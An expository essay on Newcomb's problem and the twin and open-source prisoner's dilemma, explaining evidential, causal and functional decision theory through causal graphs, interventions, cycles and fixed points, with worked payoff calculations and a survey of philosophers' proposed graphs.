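# Causal loops in Newcomb's problem and the open-source prisoner's dilemma

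## What are the two problems, and what does a causal graph say?

Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are thought experiments about how an agent should choose when another party predicts the agent, resembles it or reads its source code. Newcomb's problem belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should act. The prisoner's dilemma belongs to game theory, which studies several agents whose choices affect one another. Writers often draw both problems as causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. In the standard theory of these graphs, no path of arrows may lead back to its starting point.

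### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was one-boxing. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor is right 99% of the time, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. The agent knows all this. The predictor has left, and the contents of the opaque box will not change.

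Write D for the agent's decision, P for the prediction and U for the payoff, with dollars standing in for how much the agent values the outcome. U depends on D and P together:

| | P = one-box (box full) | P = two-box (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| D = one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| D = two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There are two respectable ways to work out what each choice is worth, and they disagree.

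Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news. The agent supposes that they have one-boxed, asks how likely the box is to be full given that fact, and weighs the payoffs accordingly. This is conditioning on the decision:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose effects are best. Taking a box has no effect on a forecast that the predictor has already made, so the chance that the box is full has to be the same in both sums. Call that chance f:

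- One-boxing: f × $1,000,000.
- Two-boxing: f × $1,001,000 + (1 − f) × $1,000 = f × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever f is, so an agent who follows CDT doesn't need to know f. This second calculation treats the decision as an intervention, something set from outside.

The conflict arises even if the predictor is barely better than a coin flip. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis showed that one-boxing has the higher evidential expected value whenever the predictor's average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Here r is 0.001, so the threshold is 0.5005. Lewis also pointed out that the prediction could come during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Making the prediction early is a convenient way to ensure this.

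Two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, meaning that it pays more in every column of the table. But dominance reasoning is safe only when the columns are independent of the rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because the effort would be wasted whether they are going to pass or fail. The student overlooks that studying changes the chance of passing. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about what "independent" means. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an evidential theorist requires the columns to be *probabilistically* independent of the act, so that learning of the act would not shift their probabilities, while a causal theorist requires only that the act have no influence on them. Both kinds of independence fail in the student's case. In Newcomb's problem, the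 prediction is causally independent of the decision but strongly correlated with it.

Each side has an argument that its supporters find nearly unanswerable. In the textbook's argument for two-boxing, a friend who wants the agent to do well has seen inside the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent can follow the advice without hearing it. The argument for one-boxing is that people who one-box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who two-box nearly always leave with $1,000. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are also richer than other passengers, but flying business class doesn't make them rich. On their view, one-boxers had a better pair of boxes in front of them and left $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays people for what they will predictably do, whatever their reasoning,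 so anyone who predictably takes one box can get the million. They defend a rival to both theories, functional decision theory (FDT), on which an agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or predicts that procedure.

Nozick remarked that people "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", each half thinking the other silly. Newcomb was a one-boxer. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with him, recalls that Newcomb explained his choice by asking, "why fight a God-like being?"

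### The prisoner's dilemma, with a twin and with open source code

In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where more is better and the row player's payoff comes first, the game is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
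|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore dominates for both players, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, any four payoffs create the same dilemma if they rank, from best to worst, lone defection, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and lone cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone.

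In the *twin* version, the agent's opponent is a psychological duplicate who reasons from the same considerations in the same way, and both of them know it. This connects their choices, even though they still sit in separate rooms and neither can affect the other. An agent who follows EDT treats cooperating as strong evidence that the twin cooperates too, so it compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. An agent who follows CDT reasons that its choice has no effect on the twin's, and defects. If c is the chance that the twin cooperates, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth 5c + (1 − c) = 1 + 4c, so defecting is better by 1 + c, which is always at least 1.

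The twin case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin's move in place of the prediction. Lewis went further and said the two are the same problem. In Lewis's version, each prisoner may take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* prisoner declines the $1,000. Each then faces Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner as the predictor. A copy of the agent in an identical situation is about the best predictor one could build. Lewis favored taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and, consistently, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, however alike the two prisoners might be.

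The payoffs affect how alike the players must be for the theories to give different answers. Let m be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, conditioning on the agent's choice gives an expected payoff of 3m for cooperating and m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m for defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff only when m is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two people who think somewhat alike would easily exceed the 50.05% threshold in Newcomb's problem but might well fall short of this one. When m is 99%, the expected payoff is 2.97 for cooperating and 1.04 for defecting.

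The twin can also be software. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a twin dilemma in which the agent can see that its opponent has the same source code, but can find out what the code will do only by making its own decision.

The *open-source* version drops the requirement that the two players be alike. Each player writes a program that receives the full text of the other program and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The payoff table is the same. A program may ignore the other's text and always defect, or it may base its move on what the other program would do. FairBot, for example, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

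For the people writing the programs, defection no longer dominates as it did in the original game. A defecting program still earns more than a cooperating one against a program that ignores its input. But if the opposing program cooperates with some texts and defects against others, a player can change its move by submitting a different program, and may thereby raise their own payoff from 1 to 3. A prisoner in a sealed cell has no such influence on the accomplice. This influence is ordinary causation, since the opposing program receives the text before it outputs a move. The relation between the two moves is harder to classify when each program bases its own move on what the other's will be.

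### Causal graphs

The difference between conditioning and intervening is easiest to see in an example without a predictor. Let A be the air pressure, B the reading on a barometer, and S whether there is a storm. Low pressure makes the barometer read low and a storm more likely, but the barometer doesn't affect the weather. The causal graph therefore has arrows from A to B and from A to S, and no others.

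Along with the arrows, the graph needs a table for each variable, giving the probability of its values for each setting of its direct causes (its "parents" in the graph). Suppose that:

- pressure is low on 25% of days;
- the barometer reads low on 90% of low-pressure days and on 10% of the others;
- a storm comes on 80% of low-pressure days and on 20% of the others.

The probability of any complete combination of values is then the product of one entry from each table:

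Pr(A, B, S) = Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) × Pr(S | A).

This is the graph's *factorisation*. The chance of low pressure, a low reading and a storm together is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.18. The missing arrow between B and S means that once the pressure is known, the barometer reading adds no information about the storm.

Now suppose somebody sees a low barometer reading. Low readings occur on 30% of days (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1), and three quarters of those are low-pressure days, so the chance of a storm given a low reading is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%.

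Suppose instead that somebody opens the case and pushes the needle down. The reading is low, but it is no longer a sign of a storm. The theory of causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, represents this with the operation do(B = low). It deletes the arrows into B, fixes B at "low", and leaves every other table unchanged. The factor Pr(B | A) drops out of the product, leaving Pr(A) × Pr(S | A). The chance of a storm is now 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35%, the same as on any other day.

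An arrow therefore represents more than a correlation. A graph with the arrow reversed would give the same probabilities for A and B, since Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) equals Pr(B) × Pr(A | B). But the two graphs differ in what happens when somebody moves the needle. The pressure stays the same if the arrow runs from pressure to needle, and changes if it runs from needle to pressure.

With this notation the two decision theories take one line each. Leaving aside anything the agent observes first, MacDermott and colleagues write the quantity to maximise, where E stands for the expected value and d for an available act, as

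- E[U | D = d] for EDT, and
- E[U | do(D = d)] for CDT.

EDT's formula is undefined for an act that the agent is certain not to perform, because it would have to condition on an event of probability zero. CDT's formula is defined for such acts, but it requires the causal graph's arrows as well as the probabilities. The two formulas give the same answer when the act is correlated with the rest of the world only through its effects, as they do for most everyday choices.

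The two quantities also correspond to different ways of collecting data. If a thousand people choose freely in Newcomb's problem, the one-boxers will average about $990,000 and the two-boxers about $11,000. If an experimenter instead assigns the choices by coin tosses that the predictor can't foresee, the opaque box will be full about equally often in both groups, and the two-boxers will average about $1,000 more. EDT uses the averages from the first study and CDT those from the second. Defenders of both theories accept all these figures but disagree about which set should guide a person facing the choice.

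The product rule works because the graph has no cycles. In a finite graph without cycles, at least one variable has no arrows coming in. If we list that variable first and remove it, the remaining graph also has no cycles, so we can repeat the step until every variable is listed after all its parents. We can then draw values in that order, because each variable's table needs only values already drawn. The resulting probabilities add up to 1 because each table's entries do for any given parent values. The probability of a complete combination is the chance of the first value, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. In the graph, each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its parents, so every factor in this product is a table entry. The tables therefore fix exactly one joint distribution. The same holds if *structural equations* replace the tables. Each equation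 gives a variable's value as a function of its parents and a random term, so once the random terms have values, the equations can be solved in order, each with a single answer.

In a cycle, there is no variable to start from. Let X and Y be two switches, each on or off, with an arrow in both directions. If each switch copies the other, the product Pr(X | Y) × Pr(Y | X) equals 1 for "both on" and 1 for "both off", so the products add up to 2 instead of 1. If X copies Y while Y does the opposite of X, the product is 0 for all four combinations. Each switch's conditional probability table is valid on its own, but the product is not a probability distribution in either case.

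In Newcomb's problem, the prediction seems to depend on a choice the agent makes later, so a causal graph of the problem would need an arrow pointing backwards in time. The graph for the open-source prisoner's dilemma would need arrows that form a loop, because each program's move seems to depend on the other's.

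## Does Newcomb's problem contain a loop?

The arrow that seems to run backwards in Newcomb's problem leads from the decision D to the prediction P. In *Saving Time* (2021), Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained that people want to draw this arrow because they want to think of the decision as coming before the boxes are filled, although it physically comes after.

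### Physical order and logical order

*Physical order* is the order in which events happen in time. An atom-by-atom simulation of the whole scene would reach the filling of the opaque box before the decision. *Logical order* is a proposed order in which a fact comes before whatever depends on it, even if the dependent event happened earlier in time. The forecast depends on what the agent will choose, so the choice comes first in logical order.

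Garrabrant wants to keep both orders, the choice before the forecast and the forecast before the choice. The simulation describes the atoms correctly, but those atoms make up an agent, and Garrabrant thinks the agent shouldn't choose as if nothing depended on the choice. But if the choice and the forecast each come before the other in the same sense of "before", then the choice comes before itself, which is impossible.

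We could say instead that "before" has two senses, one for the agent and one for the physicist. Garrabrant thinks this is right but not enough. Nobody knows where logical order comes from or how an agent could learn it, and the two orders seem entangled. In some problems, such as the one with two FairBots, the loop also looks like an important part of their structure.

The causal graph of the ordinary Newcomb problem has no cycle, even though the arrow from D to P points backward in time. A cycle would also need a path from P back to D, and there is none because the agent chooses without seeing the prediction or the contents of the box. (With a transparent box, there would be one.) The arrows are D → P, D → U and P → U, so we can list the variables in the order D, P, U, with each one after its parents.

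A cycle does appear if we add what the predictor bases the forecast on. Let C be the state of the agent that the predictor examined, perhaps as recorded in a brain scan or a psychological profile. C influences the forecast, P, and presumably also the choice, D, which is why it is useful for predicting the choice. So the graph has the arrows C → P and C → D. Now suppose the agent insists that the choice makes a difference to the forecast. The predictor had only C to go on, so the choice would have to make a difference to C, which requires an arrow D → C. Together with C → D, this arrow forms a loop.

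Everyday choices can look circular in a similar way. When people take an umbrella because it will keep them dry, a later event seems to explain an earlier one. The loop disappears once the expectation of staying dry, which comes before taking the umbrella, has its own node. Garrabrant hopes to remove the loop in Newcomb's problem similarly, with an abstract model of the action that comes before the boxes are filled. Other writers have tried simpler fixes, such as leaving out one of the arrows or changing what it means.

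### A common cause behind both

The most ordinary causal diagram keeps C → D and C → P and has no arrow between D and P. The decision D and the forecast P are correlated because they have a common cause, C, like a barometer reading and a storm.

Some made-up numbers help here. Suppose that half of all agents have a disposition to one-box and half have a disposition to two-box. The predictor reads the disposition without error, and agents act on their disposition 99% of the time. The forecast is then right for 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers, as in the standard story. Here is what the two options are worth if we condition on the decision, intervene on the decision, or intervene on the disposition:

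| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on D | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Intervene on D | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Intervene on C | $1,000,010 | $990 |

An agent who follows EDT uses the top row and one-boxes. An agent who follows CDT uses the middle row and two-boxes, because do(D) deletes the arrow from C to D and leaves the box full half the time either way. In the bottom row, somebody sets the agent's disposition before the predictor looks at it, and the agent then acts on it 99% of the time. A disposition to one-box guarantees a full box. (The extra $10 comes from the 1% of occasions when the agent takes both boxes after all.)

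A two-boxer can accept every figure in this table. It would be rational to take a pill that made you a one-boxer before the predictor examined you. But once you are standing in front of the boxes, it is too late for the pill to affect the prediction, and you can only set D.

A medical example with the same graph seems to support two-boxing. In it, smoking is harmless, but a gene makes people both inclined to smoke and prone to cancer. Smokers get more cancer than non-smokers, but giving up smoking wouldn't lower anyone's risk. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, point out that people who give up smoking to lower their chance of cancer have the gene as often as smokers do, so they lose the pleasure of smoking for nothing, whereas people who one-box to get the million do get it.

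If a common cause C explains the predictor's success, C has to cover whatever settles the choice of people who think the problem through. It can't be an urge that careful reasoning would override. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The Philosopher's Paradox*, take the common cause to be the agent's psychological make-up and argue for one-boxing. Others take it to be a logical fact about what the agent's decision procedure outputs.

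In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who had defended two-boxing for many years, uses the same kind of graph to argue for one-boxing without giving up causal decision theory. Here C is the whole decision situation, meaning the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. C contains a smaller graph that the agent uses to deliberate, and this smaller graph has an arrow from D to P. Spohn holds that this arrow guides the decision but isn't causal, and that the causation comes from C in the larger graph. He forbids intervening on D in the larger graph, because deleting C → D would describe an agent whose act has nothing to do with their own reasons.

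This is an ingenious way to keep the arrow without backward causation, but it isn't clear what the arrow means. Roland Poellinger's *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* (2013) replies with a different graph. Poellinger objects that if the arrow from D to P stands for a common cause, and that common cause is again the decision situation, the explanation never ends. Spohn's picture also seems to turn deciding into finding out what one was already inclined to do. And if the agent may only observe how values spread through the graph, and never intervene, the reasoning looks evidential, which would make it the same as the top row of the table.

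### A link that intervention doesn't cut

Poellinger's own graph adds a kind of link that standard causal graphs lack, called an "epistemic contour". This is an undirected, one-to-one connection between two variables that represents non-causal knowledge. For example, the price of a coat in dollars doesn't cause its price in euros, but at a fixed exchange rate nobody can set one without setting the other. Intervening on either variable therefore deletes the causal arrows into both but leaves the link between them in place.

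In Newcomb's problem, Poellinger puts such a link between the act (D) and the prediction (P). Ordinary arrows lead from the agent's deliberation to the act, from the prediction to the preparation of the boxes, and from there to the payoff. Setting D to one-boxing deletes the arrow from deliberation to D, but it also sets P to one-boxing, so the box is full and the agent should one-box. The graph contains no backward arrow, although information travels back in time along the link. Poellinger concedes that this isn't a defensible account of the physics, and offers it as an account of what we mean by "prediction".

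The comparison with exchange rates is loose, because a dollar price and a euro price describe one fact, while a forecast and an act are separate events. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the forecast and the act differ in the other 1% of cases, which a one-to-one link doesn't allow. The link is also symmetrical, so setting P should set D. But if somebody bribed the predictor to forecast one-boxing whatever the scan showed, an agent who didn't know about the bribe would presumably choose as before. Poellinger could answer that a forecast made for a bribe isn't really a prediction, but then the link holds only as long as nobody interferes, which is also true of an ordinary correlation.

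### An arrow against the clock

We can also accept the arrow from D to P as ordinary causation that runs backward in time. Setting D then changes the chance that the box is full. CDT's two sums become $990,000 and $11,000, the same as EDT's, so the two theories agree on one-boxing. The idea that Newcomb problems may involve unusual causal relations goes back, according to Price and Liu, to Nozick's original paper and a longer discussion by the philosopher J. L. Mackie in 1977.

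Mackie asked how the predictor manages to be right so often, and drew a different diagram for each answer:

- A hidden trapdoor removes the million if the agent reaches for the second box. One-boxing is correct, and the causation is ordinary.
- The agent plays many rounds and the predictor learns from them. One-boxing is again correct, because today's choice affects tomorrow's box.
- The choice causes the earlier forecast. One-boxing is correct here too.
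- The predictor has been lucky so far. The agent should take both boxes.
- The predictor is a hypnotist who makes people choose in line with what is already in the box. The arrow then runs from P to D, and two-boxing would pay if only the agent were free to do it.

The story doesn't explain why the prediction is accurate, and backward causation is one of several possible explanations on this list. Few people would consider it the most likely. But Price and Liu's argument doesn't need it to be likely, because the argument is about what we mean when we call something a cause.

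Price and Liu start from an example that the philosopher Michael Dummett published in 1954. Somebody notices that if they say "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill. Months of investigation turn up no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would then be rational to say "Click!" so that the envelope would not contain a bill, even though someone sealed it the day before. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence per "Click!", which makes this a Newcomb problem, since keeping quiet saves tuppence whatever is in the envelope. In 1954 Dummett called the relation between the word and the missing bill "quasi-causal", but by 1964 he was willing to call it backwards causation.

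If Dummett may do this, so may a one-boxer, and Price and Liu argue that the two-boxer has no good objection. If the two-boxer says that D can't cause P because causes never come after their effects, they must explain why that rule should determine what it is rational to do, when people who ignore it predictably end up richer. The two-boxer could instead say that A causes B just when doing A is a rational way to get B. But then we can't know what causes what until we know what is rational, so CDT can't help someone decide how many boxes to take. Counterfactuals don't settle the dispute either. When the two-boxer says, "If you had taken both, you would have had another $1,000," the one-boxer replies that the opaque box would then have been empty.

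In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Huw Price (2011) argued for a modest subjectivism about causation, the view that causal beliefs are partly beliefs about what it makes sense to do. Price gave the New Statesman (2025) a shorter version, saying that he wants the million to be in the box and that "one-boxing gets me that. So it counts as a cause!"

I think the two-boxer has a better criterion than the order of events, which is whether the correlation between choice and forecast remains when unforeseeable coin tosses determine the choice. If the choice really caused the forecast, the correlation would remain, just as a light switch works whoever or whatever pushes it. Instead, the correlation disappears. By this test, the ordinary problem has no arrow from D to P, regardless of which event came first.

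Price and Liu could still ask why a result about coin tosses should guide somebody who isn't tossing a coin. The forecast tracks choices that people reach by thinking, and the agent is about to make such a choice. So the test shows that the forecast doesn't depend on the act when the act comes from outside the agent. The two sides disagree about whether deliberation should count as coming from outside.

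### Learning the arrow

All of these drawings fix the graph in advance, and the dispute is over which graph is right. In Stuart Armstrong's "(a)causal decision theory", or ACDT, the agent learns the graph. Like CDT, it first deletes the arrows into its decision, D. It then considers graphs with extra arrows from D to other variables, works out which graph best fits its experience, and intervenes on D in that graph. ACDT does not specify whether an extra arrow stands for backward causation or for something more complicated, such as the existence of a predictor.

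A simple betting game shows how ACDT differs from CDT. The agent says "zero" or "one". It wins 3 if a predictor has forecast the other answer and loses 1 if the predictor has forecast correctly. A CDT agent treats the forecast as independent of its answer, so it picks whichever answer it thinks the predictor is less likely to have forecast. It expects to win at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 per round. Against a near-perfect predictor it loses 1 almost every time, but it keeps playing because no result can make it add an arrow from its answer to the forecast in its causal graph. An ACDT agent learns after a few rounds that a graph with this arrow (D → P) fits the results better, and it leaves the game. In a repeated Newcomb problem, an ACDT agent learns to one-box.

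The method is much less useful to an agent that faces Newcomb's problem once. The agent may have watched other people play, but it must first learn that their results are a guide to its own. What it learns also depends on how it chooses while learning. If it experimented by tossing coins that the predictor couldn't foresee, it would settle on the graph without the arrow and two-box. So experience doesn't show whether the one-boxer's graph or the two-boxer's is right, because each is accurate for a different way of choosing.

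### One distribution, two games

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the quarrel comes from a question with a missing part. Write Pr(D, P) for the joint distribution of the decision and the prediction. It has two factorisations:

- Pr(D, P) = Pr(D) × Pr(P | D)
- Pr(D, P) = Pr(P) × Pr(D | P)

Any joint distribution factors both ways, so the two factorizations conflict only when we say who sets which factor. One-boxers, whom Wolpert and Benford call "Fearful", use the upper line and assume that the predictor sets Pr(P | D), the accuracy of the forecast, while the agent sets Pr(D). With a perfect predictor, the agent then does best by one-boxing with probability 1, and gets $1,000,000.

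The two-boxer, called "Realist", uses the lower line. The predictor sets Pr(P), and the agent sets Pr(D | P). The agent can't see the forecast, so Pr(D | P) must be the same for both forecasts. Two-boxing with certainty is then the best choice.

These are different games, and nobody can play both at once. If D has the same distribution whatever P is, then P has the same distribution whatever D is. If the chance of a one-boxing forecast is f, the forecast is right for a share f of one-boxers and 1 − f of two-boxers. These shares add to 100%, so they can't both be 99%. Their average is 50%, which is below Lewis's threshold of 50.05%, so even an agent who follows EDT would two-box in this game.

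The only escape is for the agent to be certain of one act, so that the accuracy for the other act never comes up. Wolpert and Benford prove this for every accuracy above one half, and conclude that perfect prediction is a red herring. (Accuracy does still matter inside Fearful's game, where the agent should two-box if it falls below the threshold.)

The argument does not depend on when the forecast happens. The equations would be the same if the "predictor" watched the agent choose and then filled the box. In that version, Fearful would be worrying that the predictor can see the choice, while Realist would be assuming that the agent can hide it completely, so that the predictor has to guess. These two sets of assumptions look nothing alike, which is some evidence that the usual version of the problem hides a difference between them.

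But Realist misrepresents the two-boxer. Realist assumes that the choice and the forecast are *probabilistically* independent, while Lewis and other causal decision theorists assume only *causal* independence. In the common-cause graph, the two are causally independent but not probabilistically independent. With the numbers above, the forecast is right 99% of the time, yet intervening on D leaves the chance of a full box at 50%. Wolpert and Benford count it as a merit that their analysis does without causality. But without it they can't state the two-boxer's claim, which is about Pr(P | do(D)), because a joint distribution over D and P doesn't contain that quantity, as the barometer example showed. They are right that the story doesn't specify what the agent gets to set, but wrong to offer only two possibilities, since neither is the one that most two-boxers have in mind.

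### Setting the act or setting the theory

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026) gives the agent's decision theory a separate node, T. G stands for the background facts that the predictor may use, such as age, sex and education. G influences T, the prediction (P) and the decision (D). T influences D, partly through the agent's beliefs about the world. No arrow runs from D to P, because the prediction comes first, or from P to D, because the agent doesn't know the prediction.

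The important arrow, T → P, belongs in the graph if the predictor uses things that a person's decision theory affects, such as eye movements, body language or neural activity, but not if it uses only age, sex and education. In both cases the graph has no cycle, because every arrow points forward in the order G, T, beliefs, P, D, U.

Sjölander then asks which theory a policy-maker should promote, if education or regulation could make the whole population follow it. Assume that everybody has correct beliefs. A population that follows CDT two-boxes. A population that follows EDT one-boxes, as long as the predictor forecasts two-boxing more often for two-boxers than for one-boxers by a margin of more than 0.001. (This is Lewis's threshold again, in another form.) Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing forecast rises when the policy-maker sets T to CDT instead of EDT. The switch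 to CDT gains each person $1,000 from the transparent box and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average from the opaque one. So the EDT population does better when

Δ > $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.001.

If Δ is 0.98, the EDT population is ahead by $979,000 a head. If Δ is zero, it is behind by $1,000.

We can't infer Δ from the predictor's track record. Suppose that at present, people with a certain education nearly always one-box and everybody else nearly always two-boxes. A predictor who looks only at education could be right 99% of the time. But if the policy-maker converts everybody to EDT, the forecasts won't change, and people without that education will one-box and find nothing. A predictor who reads brains could have the same track record but would notice the conversion, so the best policy would be the opposite of the best policy under the education-based predictor.

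Sjölander prefers "personal decision theory" to both EDT and CDT. It tells agents to choose the act under which they expect their own payoff to be highest, whereas CDT uses the population's average payoff under each act. Sjölander proves that no theory does better, provided that beliefs are correct and a theory affects people's payoffs only through their acts. Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition, because T also affects the payoff through P. Personal decision theory two-boxes. It does exactly as well as CDT, assuming the predictor treats theories alike if they lead to the same act.

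A theory that recommends randomising could beat them all if the predictor forecasts whichever act is more probable. An agent who two-boxes 49% of the time would then always get the million and sometimes the thousand too, for an average of $1,000,490. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves out the million for anyone it expects to choose at random.

Sjölander also addresses a small loop in the definition of EDT. The agent chooses by consulting the expected payoff given each act, but that expectation depends on how agents choose. Sjölander answers that the agent consults a *model* of the expectation, which exists before the choice and helps to cause it. The facts about the population come afterwards and may match the model. As in the umbrella example, a belief about a later fact helps to cause the act, rather than the fact itself.

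A two-boxer need not be persuaded by this. In Sjölander's graph, do(D) does not change P, so someone in front of the boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, even when Δ is 0.98. The policy-maker's figures come from do(T), and a person in front of the boxes is not a policy-maker. A one-boxer will answer that T takes effect through a person deciding by a theory, so it makes no sense to treat D as adjustable while T stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares would intervene on a third node, the output of the decision procedure.

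The ordinary Newcomb's problem contains a loop only if the choice alters the earlier state that produced it, and neither one-boxers nor two-boxers have to claim that it does. Both could use the same acyclic graph and still disagree about which node the agent controls when choosing, because the graph doesn't specify this.

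## What if the agent sees the prediction before choosing?

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see into the opaque box, so the causal graph has no arrow from the prediction P to the decision D. In *Transparent Newcomb*, the agent can see into both boxes, so it knows whether the million is there before choosing and can act differently in the two cases. The graph therefore needs an arrow P → D. If the prediction also depends on the choice, the graph needs D → P as well, and the two arrows form a cycle.

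Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, credits a version of the problem to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who used it to show that followers of EDT can end up poor too. Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* (2006) contains another version, explained why the opaque box matters in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. If the predictor runs a fast simulation of the agent, an opaque box keeps the agent from learning the result before choosing, so the simulation doesn't have to predict its own result. With a transparent box, the simulation has to include what the agent sees inside, which depends on the simulation's result.

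Replacing D → P with a common cause C, as in the ordinary problem, leaves the arrows C → P, C → D and P → D, which form no cycle. But the predictor's job is no easier, because the prediction must still be right after the agent has seen it, and whether any prediction can be right depends on how the agent responds.

### Four decision rules

A decision rule specifies what an agent would do after each possible observation. Here the agent can see a full box or an empty one and can take one box or both, so there are four rules. Suppose the predictor is perfect and fills the box exactly when the agent will one-box. To test a rule, we first suppose the box is full and check whether the agent takes one box, as predicted. Then we suppose it is empty and check whether the agent takes both.

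| Decision rule | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-boxes (forecast right) | One-boxes (forecast wrong) | One: $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Two-boxes (forecast wrong) | Two-boxes (forecast right) | One: $1,000 |
| One-box only if full | One-boxes (forecast right) | Two-boxes (forecast right) | Two: $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| One-box only if empty | Two-boxes (forecast wrong) | One-boxes (forecast wrong) | None |

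A consistent outcome is a *fixed point*, an assignment of values that satisfies every equation of a loop at once. There are two equations here: the prediction equals the act, and the act is whatever the rule prescribes after that prediction. An agent who one-boxes only if the box is full copies the prediction, while the predictor copies the act, just like two switches that copy each other. An agent who one-boxes only if the box is empty does the opposite of the prediction, like the pair of switches that can never settle. (The general theory of cyclic equations asks when a loop has exactly one solution.)

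More computing power wouldn't help the predictor against this contrarian agent, who makes either prediction false. So "the predictor is perfect" is partly an assumption about the agent. An agent who copies the prediction creates a different problem, because the predictor will be right whether or not it fills the box. Nothing in the story determines which it does, although the agent wins $999,000 more if the box is full.

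### The same trouble without any arrows

We might try to avoid the problem by making the predictor fallible, or by describing only how often things happen, without mentioning causes. Suppose the box is full on 99% of the occasions when the agent one-boxes and empty on 99% of the occasions when it two-boxes.

Let f be the chance that the box is full, a the chance that the agent one-boxes on seeing a full box, and b the chance that the agent one-boxes on seeing an empty box. Among the occasions of one-boxing, full boxes outnumber empty ones by 99 to 1:

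f × a / ((1 − f) × b) = 99.

Among the occasions of two-boxing, it is the other way round:

f × (1 − a) / ((1 − f) × (1 − b)) = 1/99.

If we divide the first equation by the second, f cancels:

[a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)] = 99 × 99 = 9,801.

The odds that the agent one-boxes when it sees a full box are a / (1 − a). These must therefore be 9,801 times the odds that it one-boxes when it sees an empty box. An agent who one-boxes 99% of the time when the box is full and 1% of the time when it is empty fits the description, provided the box is full half the time. An agent who tosses a fair coin when the box is empty would have to one-box about 99.99% of the time when it is full.

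For a contrarian who two-boxes on 90% of full boxes and one-boxes on 90% of empty ones, the ratio is 1/81 instead of 9,801, so the description is false. The calculation doesn't apply to an agent who always makes the same choice, because half of the description never comes into play. The percentages could also describe a population, and the ratio would then have to hold for the population as a whole. Strict contrarians could make up at most 1% of that population, since the predictor is wrong about every one of them.

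This calculation doesn't mention causes, and MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the issue isn't fundamentally about causality. The story specifies too many probabilities. A joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables has only three free parameters, but the story gives two probabilities for the predictor's accuracy, one for each act, and the agent's decision rule gives two more. Unless these four probabilities happen to be consistent, no joint distribution can satisfy them all.

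### Predicting the rule instead of the act

MacDermott and colleagues fix the problem by making the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule rather than on its decision. In their version, the predictor fills the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box *on seeing the box full*. Drescher's predictor does the same by simulating the agent seeing the million. The predictor no longer has to know what the agent will see. It only has to predict how the agent would respond to a full box, and every decision rule gives exactly one answer to that.

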